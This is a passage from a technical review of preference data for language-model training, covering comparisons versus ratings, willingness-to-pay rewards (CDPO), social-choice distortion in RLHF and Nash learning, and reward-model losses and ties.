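| True difference, in standard deviations of the noise | Annotators who pick the better answer | Information kept | Comparisons needed to match one numerical report |
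|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that a yes-or-no summary of a normally distributed measurement can keep at most 2/π of its information about the mean. It also gives a procedure that reaches this limit by using earlier responses to choose the next question. A grader could do the equivalent by using early verdicts to match each answer with opponents of similar quality.

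Comparisons are therefore most efficient between items close in quality, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues advise. When two items are far apart in quality, a few verdicts establish which is better, and more verdicts add little.

High agreement among annotators can mean that the comparisons were too easy to provide much information. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions better matched its image, and any two judges agreed 95% of the time on average, partly because many pairs of captions were far apart in quality. If the gap in quality were the same for every pair, 95% agreement would mean that about 97% of people picked the better match, and each judgment would keep only about 14% of the information in a numerical report.

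### Testing both formats on a pilot sample

If people compared items by scoring each one in their heads, the noise in a comparison would be √2 × σc, because it would combine the noise from two scores. Reporting only the sign of the difference would then lose at least 36% of the information, as the data processing inequality implies. Comparing is more informative only if seeing the items together removes enough noise to make up for this loss. For close items and a large pool, the noise has to be at least 20% lower than in the difference between two separate scores, since √(2/π) is about 0.80. For items two standard deviations apart, it has to be 64% lower.

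The Mechanical Turk error rates don't establish a margin that large. *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the journal version of the 2015 paper, concludes from them only that the noise in a comparison is below √2 × σc.

Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot to collect a few judgments in each format on items with known answers, then estimating the noise in each format and choosing accordingly. Suppose the noise in the pilot scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Suppose also that when the same raters compare answers that are truly 1 point apart, they pick the better one 84% of the time, which implies comparison noise of 1 point. In a large pool, each score contributes about 0.50 units of information about a difference. Each comparison contributes 0.64 if the answers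 are nearly equal and 0.44 if they are a point apart. Comparing is therefore better for nearly equal answers, and scoring is slightly better for answers a point apart unless comparisons are cheaper.

Open-ended answers from a language model have no known true scores, so the average judgment of a large panel would have to serve as a substitute.

### Peer grading and exam marking

Instructors of very large courses can't mark every essay, so some have students mark each other's. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, argue that students should only rank the work, because their grading scales differ and may have uneven steps. They tested the idea in a class of about 170, where students scored project posters and reports out of 10. They inferred a ranking of all the projects from only the order of each student's scores.

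Most methods misordered 20% to 30% of pairs relative to the staff's final grades, and there was no evidence that methods using the full scores did better. Simply averaging the scores worked surprisingly well. The staff's judgments were also imprecise, since the teaching assistants disagreed with one another on how to order 34% of pairs of reports.

These rankings came from scores, so the data processing inequality applies, and an ideal method using the scores could not have done worse than one using the rankings. In a Coursera class with 1,879 students, discarding the scores made predictions less accurate. Shah and colleagues turned 7,242 peer grades into 16,310 comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which picked the wrong winner in 27.2% of held-out comparisons. Predicting the winner from each student's median grade was wrong in 24.1%. The Bradley-Terry model's error rate fell to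 24.2% when the researchers added the assumption that better students are better graders.

Students may also have a motive to distort the scores they give, because low grades for their peers could improve their own relative standing, as *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016) points out. Giving everyone low grades has no effect if only the order counts, but a student could still rank strong rivals last.

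According to *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks*, examiners who compare pupils' essays in pairs often get reliable results, and supporters of the method say this is because people are better at relative than absolute judgment. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher offer a simpler explanation. They studied English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16, and found that the number of judgments could account for any advantage comparison had over marking. If fifteen comparisons of an essay predict a pupil's other results better than one mark does, this may simply be because they combine more judgments.

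### Human raters of text and translations

More judgments help when single ratings are very noisy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured the reliability of human preference ratings, roughly the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items. For text, the reliability was 0.24 for one rater's scores and 0.74 for the average of nine raters' scores. If the rest of the variation is independent noise, the true difference between two randomly chosen texts is typically a little over half as large as the noise in the difference between their scores from one rater. The sign of the score difference then keeps about 57% of the information in the full score difference, so with raters this noisy, most pairs are close enough for comparisons to be fairly efficient.

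*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on professional translators. For each passage, the same three translators marked the errors in one machine translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two, with ties allowed. The table shows how closely they agreed on which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

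| Languages | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors barely improved agreement, even though Song and colleagues had picked systems of similar quality, where comparisons should be most informative. But they estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors separately.

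The largest gain came from showing annotators two translations together while still collecting detailed scores. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it identically 67% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, but only 24% of the time if they saw them separately. Separate marking therefore created score differences between translations that shared the same error, and it produced ties in only 7% of pairs, compared with 17% for side-by-side marking. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the separate markings were made in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

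## Trade-offs that comparisons within one prompt cannot settle

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so even error-free verdicts on every such pair would not show whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another. Training routinely involves such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

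In one illustration, two models are compared on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the developer values the medical fix at 100 and each of the other improvements at 0.2, A is far better.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer who has preferences over whole models. The developer prefers one answer to another on a given prompt if they prefer a model that gives the first answer to an otherwise identical model that gives the second. They prove that, even with unlimited error-free comparisons of this kind, no algorithm using only these data can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

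The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. One model gives the right dose of a drug but makes a spelling mistake in a cover letter. The other gives a dangerous dose but spells everything correctly. Two developers both prefer the right dose and correct spelling, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the spelling. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm gives both of them the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

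Someone could use common sense to rule out the developer who cares more about the letter, for instance by giving medical prompts a higher weight. That weight would be cardinal information from outside the comparisons.

The conflict arises only because training can't produce every conceivable model. If it could, it would combine the right dose with the right spelling, and ordinal data would be enough to find the best answer to each prompt. Real training is limited by the network's capacity and usually by a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports that two utility functions that rank answers in the same order lead to the same policies without such a penalty, but generally not with one.

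The theorem also assumes noiseless labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary reward models learn something about preference strength from disagreement among labels. But agreement measures consistency rather than importance, so a spelling mistake could outweigh a dangerous dose, as in the earlier example.

### Putting a price on each improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to train the reward model on willingness to pay. If an annotator would pay at most w for the better answer, the reward model minimizes

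[r(better) − r(worse) − w]²

If annotators price the medical fix at $100 and each of the other two improvements at $0.20, model A leads by $99.60. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the average of these rewards finds the best available model if annotators price every pair, the developer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and every dollar has the same value.

Cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO) applies the same squared error to DPO's implicit reward. Each pair therefore has its own target gap, w, while IPO uses the same target for every pair.

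To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum collected CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five labelers valued the improvement from one answer to the other, either in dollars or as a multiple of a reference improvement. They reported that giving a value added roughly 6% to 10% to the time each label took. Only one labeler valued each pair used in training. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

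In one published example, a labeler gave a high price of 6.34 to an answer about data structures, but the rejected answer consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. Some large prices in such data may therefore reflect corrupted text.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This evidence is weak, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly and makes no assumption about how gaps vary across pairs. A better test is how well the implicit rewards predict prices on new pairs. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower than DPO's, partly because CDPO trains on prices and DPO does not.

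### Three experiments

In the most direct experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture. If each model gives a fixed answer to each prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO favours the one with the higher total price.

CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either choice counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. The figures imply 12 such ties. Without them, CDPO was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4. In another 35 cases, both methods favoured the model that the labeler liked less. These results may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several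 versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

Another experiment replaced the annotators with a reward model whose scores were treated as the truth. For each pair of answers from UltraFeedback, CDPO received the exact gap between the scores, while DPO received only its sign. Both methods were used to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. According to the same reward model, CDPO improved on the starting model by 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with medium or large gaps. The experiment shows that CDPO can make good use of perfect cardinal labels, but it did not test whether people can provide them.

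The last experiment used the same training setup with the labelers' actual prices.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
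| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum see the loss on style as a sign that CDPO has the right priorities. The pattern fits that reading, but the evidence is weak. Both methods order pairs with about chance accuracy, and none of the figures has an error bar. The style percentages match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so the sample may be very small. CDPO won 55% more often on Arena-Hard, but that is only about two extra wins per hundred comparisons.

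The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. At 0.25, both ordered only 34.0% correctly, well below chance. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting, but accuracy varied so much with β that it is hard to say how large the benefit is. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

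### What a stated price measures

Participants in these experiments said what they would pay but didn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. If people exaggerate every price by the same factor, it does no harm, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. Uneven exaggeration could change the result, for example if people overstate what they would pay for safety because it sounds responsible, but not what they would pay for a better tone.

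Money also has to be worth the same to every labeler. A rich labeler might offer $50 for an improvement that a poorer one values just as highly but prices at $5. To correct this, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. The correction assumes that all labelers care equally about a typical improvement, so it also erases real differences in how much they care. And if one labeler received mostly medical prompts and another mostly spelling mistakes, it would shrink the medical prices relative to the others.

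Asking annotators to put a price on responses also doesn't correct for what they don't know. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose of a drug may offer a high price for a response that gives the wrong one.

### Lotteries and choices between whole models

The paper's theorem shows that no algorithm can systematically recover the most preferred model from ordinal comparisons within a prompt. The abstract states this more broadly, as a limit on any algorithm relying solely on ordinal comparisons. But a choice between two whole models is also ordinal, and in the proof's example one such choice would identify the preferred model. An appendix shows that a complete set of ordinal preferences over models determines the reward of every answer, up to a shared unit and an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

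Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility with gambles can be extended to compare fixes across prompts. A developer could choose between a model that always corrects the spelling in one response and a model that leaves the spelling alone but corrects the dose in another with probability p. If the spelling fix is worth 0.2 and the dose fix is worth 100, the developer is indifferent when p is 0.002, which shows that the dose fix is worth 500 times as much. Ten yes-or-no answers, each halving the range of possible values for p, would place this ratio between 341 and 512 without anyone having to give a number.

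Such questions have practical drawbacks. Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. Lottery questions are quicker to answer, but a 0.2% chance is hard to imagine, and Whitfill and Slocum leave these questions to future work. Lambert observes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives developers a theoretical basis for using numerical rewards, but also cites researchers who doubt that any numerical model captures all the relevant preferences, and philosophers who stress that preferences change over time.

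### Prompts as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that relying on comparisons within prompts can lead to a large loss, which the impossibility theorem doesn't quantify. The paper treats a model as a collection of strategies learned in pretraining, and later training as choosing which strategy to use for each prompt. The model can't match each prompt to its ideal strategy, so it has to use the same one for many prompts, much as voters must share one elected candidate.

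Imagining a simple case, a model might face 100 maths problems that it can't tell apart. A direct strategy solves 70 of them with short, clear answers worth 1 each. A careful strategy, which keeps checking and revising its steps, solves all 100, but its answers are long-winded and worth 0.9 each. Annotators prefer the direct answer on 70 problems and the careful one on 30, so the direct strategy wins most of the comparisons even though its average value is 0.70, against 0.90 for the careful strategy.

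Zhao and colleagues tested part of this mechanism on 50 questions, each with two correct answers, one of which included backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro served as the annotator and preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Since both answers were always correct, the test confirms the bias against careful answers but doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by learning from it.

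Their theorem concerns a model that has m strategies and is trained on unlimited, noiseless comparisons. For any training algorithm, there is some set of values for which the resulting model is worse than the best available one by a factor at least proportional to √m. This holds even if people agree about everything.

A little cardinal information removes most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of cardinal questions that grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. In practice, annotators could flag especially bad answers or report the strength of some preferences, so a developer might not need cardinal data on every pair.

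### Pooled comparisons and the Borda rule

The same difficulty arises when the voters are people. Developers usually pool many annotators' labels and fit one reward model to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when annotators differ, this doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because pooling is itself a way of aggregating their preferences.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry model resembles the Borda voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly drawn rivals. With unlimited data and a separately fitted reward for each answer, the model ranks answers by their Borda scores. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward,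 so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

For example, suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 55% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and always beats C, so its score is 0.725. The reward model ranks B first, although a majority of annotators prefer A.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how strongly each group prefers its answer. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, then B has the higher average, 0.945 to 0.55. If the majority still values A at 1 but B at only 0.1, and the minority values B at 0.3 and A at 0.1, then A has the higher average, 0.595 to 0.19. Annotators who always choose the answer they value more would give the same labels in both cases.

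The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. If the candidates included nine near-identical versions of A, each version would score about 0.51 and B 0.505, so A would move into first place even though no one's preferences had changed.

### Distortion

These examples take the average of people's utilities as the goal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support this goal. If a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Neither the theorem nor comparisons supply the weights, because comparisons can't show that one person cares more than another.

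In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and count equally. They measure how much average utility a training method can lose using distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users get, on average, a fifth of the utility that was possible. A method's overall distortion is the highest distortion it can have for any population.

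In a simple case, 51 of 100 users value answer B at 0.1 and answer A at 0, while the other 49 value A at 1 and B at 0. If nobody makes mistakes, B wins the vote. The average utility is 0.051 for B and 0.49 for A, so choosing B gives a distortion of 9.6. If the majority valued B even less, the distortion would be higher, with no upper limit.

Noise limits the damage, because people with weak preferences often choose the answer they like less. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities, and that a number, here called η, measures how reliably choices follow those utilities. When η is 10, a user chooses the better answer 99.995% of the time if the two utilities differ by 1, and 73% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

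Even then, comparisons can hide a large difference. For example, suppose one of 100 answers to a question about painkillers warns of an interaction with another common drug. The 31.6% of users who take that drug value the warning at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 68.4% value the warning at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the warning is compared with any other answer, nearly all the users who take the drug choose it, and so do 27% of the other users by mistake, so the overall split is exactly even. All the other pairs split evenly too.

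An algorithm given one comparison per user can therefore only guess which answer is special. The warning has an average utility of 0.316 and a random guess averages 0.071, so the distortion is about 4.5.

The cause is the curve that turns utility gaps into choices. At η = 10, a gap of 0.1 moves the choice rate 23 points away from an even split, while a gap ten times as large moves it only 50 points. Per unit of utility, a weak preference therefore counts 4.6 times as much as a strong one. For the weakest preferences the factor is 5, and this turns out to be the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each user provides one comparison and there are many answers. The general formula is

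(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It sets up a game in which two policies each try to produce the answer that users prefer, rather than compressing the comparisons into a single score for each answer. Training looks for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any permitted opponent. In the example with three answers, this policy would always choose A, which beats both rivals. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it would mix all three.

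The permitted opponents include the policy with the highest average utility. Nash learning at least ties with that policy, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss possible when preferences between two policies are evenly split. RLHF has no such guarantee, and its bound is the square of the formula above when the policy isn't constrained to stay close to a reference.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst distortion, Nash learning | Upper bound on distortion, RLHF without a penalty |
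|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, RLHF's worst case is at least about η, which is twice that of Nash learning. The limit on all methods may not hold if the developer records who gave each label. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Pooling labels anonymously discards this information.

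### Whether RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose η is 10 and 9,998 of 10,000 users value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The other two value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0.

X and Y almost always lose to Z, but because of the two enthusiasts, Y wins 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and X only 2.2. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model therefore scores Y above X. Suppose the reference policy produces X and Y equally often and Z almost never, and the limit on how far training can move from that policy keeps Z rare. RLHF then shifts towards Y, although Y's average utility is 0.0002 and X's is 0.1. The distortion approaches 500.

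The example works only if Z appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as X or Y, yet hardly ever in the reference policy's own answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, identifies this mismatch as the source of the exponential loss. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

The reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, studies RLHF with capped rewards. In a representative case, distortion is roughly proportional to η × B, where B limits how far the frequencies of answers in the comparison data can differ, on a logarithmic scale, from those in the reference policy. If the frequencies match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF fail.

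This defence does not remove the basic limit, since even the best method can lose a factor of 5 when η is 10. It does suggest, as a precaution, collecting comparisons of answers drawn from the reference policy itself, because a developer who reuses comparisons of other models' answers has less protection.

Measured losses are much smaller than the worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and gave each training method one simulated comparison per person. The simulated choices had no noise except for random tie-breaking, so the theoretical bound was infinite. They calculated distortion for six overlapping groups, defined by features such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for a policy that picked coffees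 at random.

The low figure for random picks shows that the possible losses in this test were small, partly because every policy had to stay fairly close to random. Nash learning still raised the population's average utility, but it left several groups worse off than random choice did. With the same amount of data, a policy that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the worst distortion to 1.08.

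## Training on ratings, comparisons and tied pairs

Few datasets contain prices. Annotators more often rate each answer separately or report that one answer is "slightly better" or "much better" than another. The loss function determines how preference strength affects the reward model.

### Six losses for one pair

Suppose a reward model currently scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, so the predicted gap g is 1, and an annotator calls that answer either "slightly better" or "much better". For each label, the table gives the loss, the push (how fast the loss falls as the gap widens) and the gap at which the loss is lowest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) codes the strength m as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

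| Loss | Formula | Loss (slightly / much) | Push (slightly / much) | Best gap (slightly / much) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | (predicted − rated)², added over both answers | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(g) | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.27 | Infinite / infinite |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | −ln σ(g − m) | 0.69 / 2.13 | 0.50 / 0.88 | Infinite / infinite |
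| Scaled Bradley-Terry | −m ln σ(g) | 0.31 / 0.94 | 0.27 / 0.81 | Infinite / infinite |
| Soft label | −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g) | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.22 | 1.1 / 2.9 |
| Ordinal regression | −ln P(grade) | 1.41 / 2.13 | 0 / 0.88 | 1 / infinite |

Squared error requires a rating for each answer. The table assumes that the model predicts 3 and 2, and the annotator rated the answers 3 and 2 in the "slightly better" case and 4 and 1 in the "much better" case. Each rating is a fixed target, so the loss rises again if the gap between the two predictions grows too wide. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay method also uses squared error, but applies it to the gap.

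Plain Bradley-Terry does not use the grade, m. The margin version, from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap between the two answers' rewards, so a "much better" answer (m = 3) has to lead by 3 to get the loss that plain Bradley-Terry gives to a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled version, which multiplies the loss by m. A "much better" pair then has the same effect as if it appeared three times in the data.

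Soft labels treat a grade as the probability p that the preferred answer is better. The table uses 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better", two of the example values in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. The loss is lower for "much better", but the gradient is larger, and only the gradient affects training.

Ordinal regression, the method that *Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes, assumes that annotators perceive the gap with logistic noise and that thresholds divide the perceived gap into grades. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the probabilities of the two grades are:

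P("slightly better") = σ(g − 0.5) − σ(g − 1.5)

P("much better") = σ(g − 3)

At a gap of 1, these are 24% and 12%. "Slightly better" is most likely at that gap, halfway between its two thresholds, so its loss has zero gradient there and would narrow a wider gap. "Much better" has no upper threshold, and its loss is identical to the margin loss with a margin of 3.

Margins and scale factors turn the grades into cardinal labels. Suppose one annotator rates answer A "much better" than answer B, while another rates B "slightly better" than A. Plain Bradley-Terry gives the two answers equal rewards. The scaled loss puts A's reward ahead by ln 3, about 1.10, and the margin loss puts it ahead by 1. Both gaps depend on the developer's choice to code "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1. Ordinal regression instead learns the thresholds from the data along with the rewards, so the developer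 has to assume only the order of the grades and the shape of the noise.

The margin and scaled losses also differ in which pairs they emphasize. When the model scores a "much better" answer 3 points below the worse one, the scaled loss has a gradient almost three times as large as the margin loss. The margin loss has the larger gradient, by a factor of more than three, when the model scores the better answer 3 points above. Wang and colleagues prefer scaling because it concentrates on serious mistakes.

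### The same answers, rated and compared

Researchers can't tell from most datasets whether ratings or comparisons are better for training, because the two kinds of label cover different prompts and responses and come from different annotators. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected both kinds for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two by choosing one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not report a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers planned to use three to five annotators per pair.

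Agreement on the grades was only moderate at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the version used here gives the most weight to large disagreements. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three grades and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

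Part of this increase is automatic, since keeping only the labels that agree best raises agreement. The 7,118 remaining pairs have clearer labels, but the final kappa doesn't measure how well annotators agree on ordinary pairs.

The grades correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues argue that this supports their view that comparisons can separate responses with the same rating.

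But random choices could produce a similar figure. If annotators saw no difference and picked a "slightly better" response by tossing a coin, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree. The procedure keeps the three most similar grades, so it would record a consistent preference whenever three annotators agreed. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied, so some of the agreement may reflect length.

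### Small differences on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that the model orders correctly, averaged over four categories. These were the results as of October 2024:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
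| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

Extrapolation takes the change in weights from the rating-trained model to the final model and extends it in the same direction. The score of 94.1 was the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time.

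The scores in the table span only 2.6 points. With 2,985 pairs and an accuracy of about 92%, the standard error of a single score is about half a point, even if every pair counts equally. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each method and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so they partly tuned the models on the benchmark used to test them. The last 0.4 points came after a search over nearly 30 extrapolation factors. The 0.3-point lead of ratings over scaled comparisons could easily be chance, and the 1.2-point gap between the plain and scaled losses is suggestive at best. Plain Bradley-Terry scored higher on reasoning, at 97.9 against 96.0, but lower on safety and difficult chat prompts.

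Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little as long as the loss makes full use of preference strength. But the margin loss also uses preference strength, and without the ratings it did no better than the plain loss.

Preference strength also made little difference in DPO versions of the same three losses. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policies' win rates were 52.8% with the plain loss, 52.6% with the margin and 52.9% with scaling, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

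The way annotators gave their labels had a larger effect. When the researchers trained DPO on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, the win rate was 47.7% on Arena-Hard and 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, another automated benchmark. Plain DPO on direct comparisons reached 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a difference of more than three standard errors. The effect on the reward model was smaller. It scored 92.9 when trained on ratings and then on pairs derived from the same ratings, against 93.7 with direct comparisons.

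Ratings also have a practical advantage, because a model trained on them predicts scores on the annotators' scale, so a developer can filter out every response below "mostly helpful". By contrast, the best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse response in its pair.

### Results with learned thresholds

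*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticizes margins, scale factors and soft labels because developers set them by hand, without a model of how annotators choose a grade. Learning the thresholds avoids this, but training may then have no finite best solution. If the model places every pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. A penalty on the size of the thresholds keeps them from growing without limit.

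The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets with graded comparisons and two benchmarks. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, which treats "A is much better" as the mirror image of "B is much better", had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Scaled Bradley-Terry was best in two, and the margin loss, soft labels and another form of ordinal regression were best in one each. Scaled Bradley-Terry beat the margin loss in 7 of the 12, which weakly supports Wang and colleagues' preference for scaling. Each result came from a single random seed.

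Ordinal regression had a clearer advantage in predicting the grades themselves. On held-out pairs, its prediction was within one grade of the annotators' label 72.5% of the time. The best reward model trained with one of the other losses reached 48.7%, using thresholds the researchers fitted after training.

When it ranked the worse response first on RewardBench, the average reward gap between the two responses was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. But the penalty on the thresholds shrinks the whole reward scale, so part of this reduction comes only from the smaller scale.

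The HelpSteer2 training set in these experiments has 8,677 pairs, while Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766. The difference is 22% of the larger set, which matches the share of pairs that averaged zero, so the ordinal models apparently learned from those near-ties too.

### Forcing, discarding or splitting a tie

Bradley-Terry assigns no probability to a tie, so a developer who uses it must decide what to do with answers that seem equally good. One option is to make annotators choose anyway. If they choose at random, their labels cancel out over many similar pairs and pull the predicted difference in reward towards zero. If they follow a rule, such as preferring the shorter response, the reward model learns the rule as if it were a real preference.

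Another option is to discard tied and nearly tied pairs. Meta did this for Llama 3, running DPO only on pairs in which annotators rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This removes noisy labels, but it also leaves the model no examples of equally good answers to train on.

A developer can also count a tie as half a win for each answer. The loss is then −½ ln σ(g) − ½ ln σ(−g), which is lowest when the gap g is zero. This is the soft-label loss with p set to 50%.

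### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two statistical models, one from 1967 and one from 1970, extend Bradley-Terry by giving ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapt both to DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge cannot detect very small differences. The judge perceives the true gap g plus logistic noise, and declares a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α. A therefore wins with probability σ(g − α), B wins with probability σ(−g − α), and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. If a and b are the strengths of the two answers, meaning the exponentials of their rewards, and ν is exp(α), the probabilities are:

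P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

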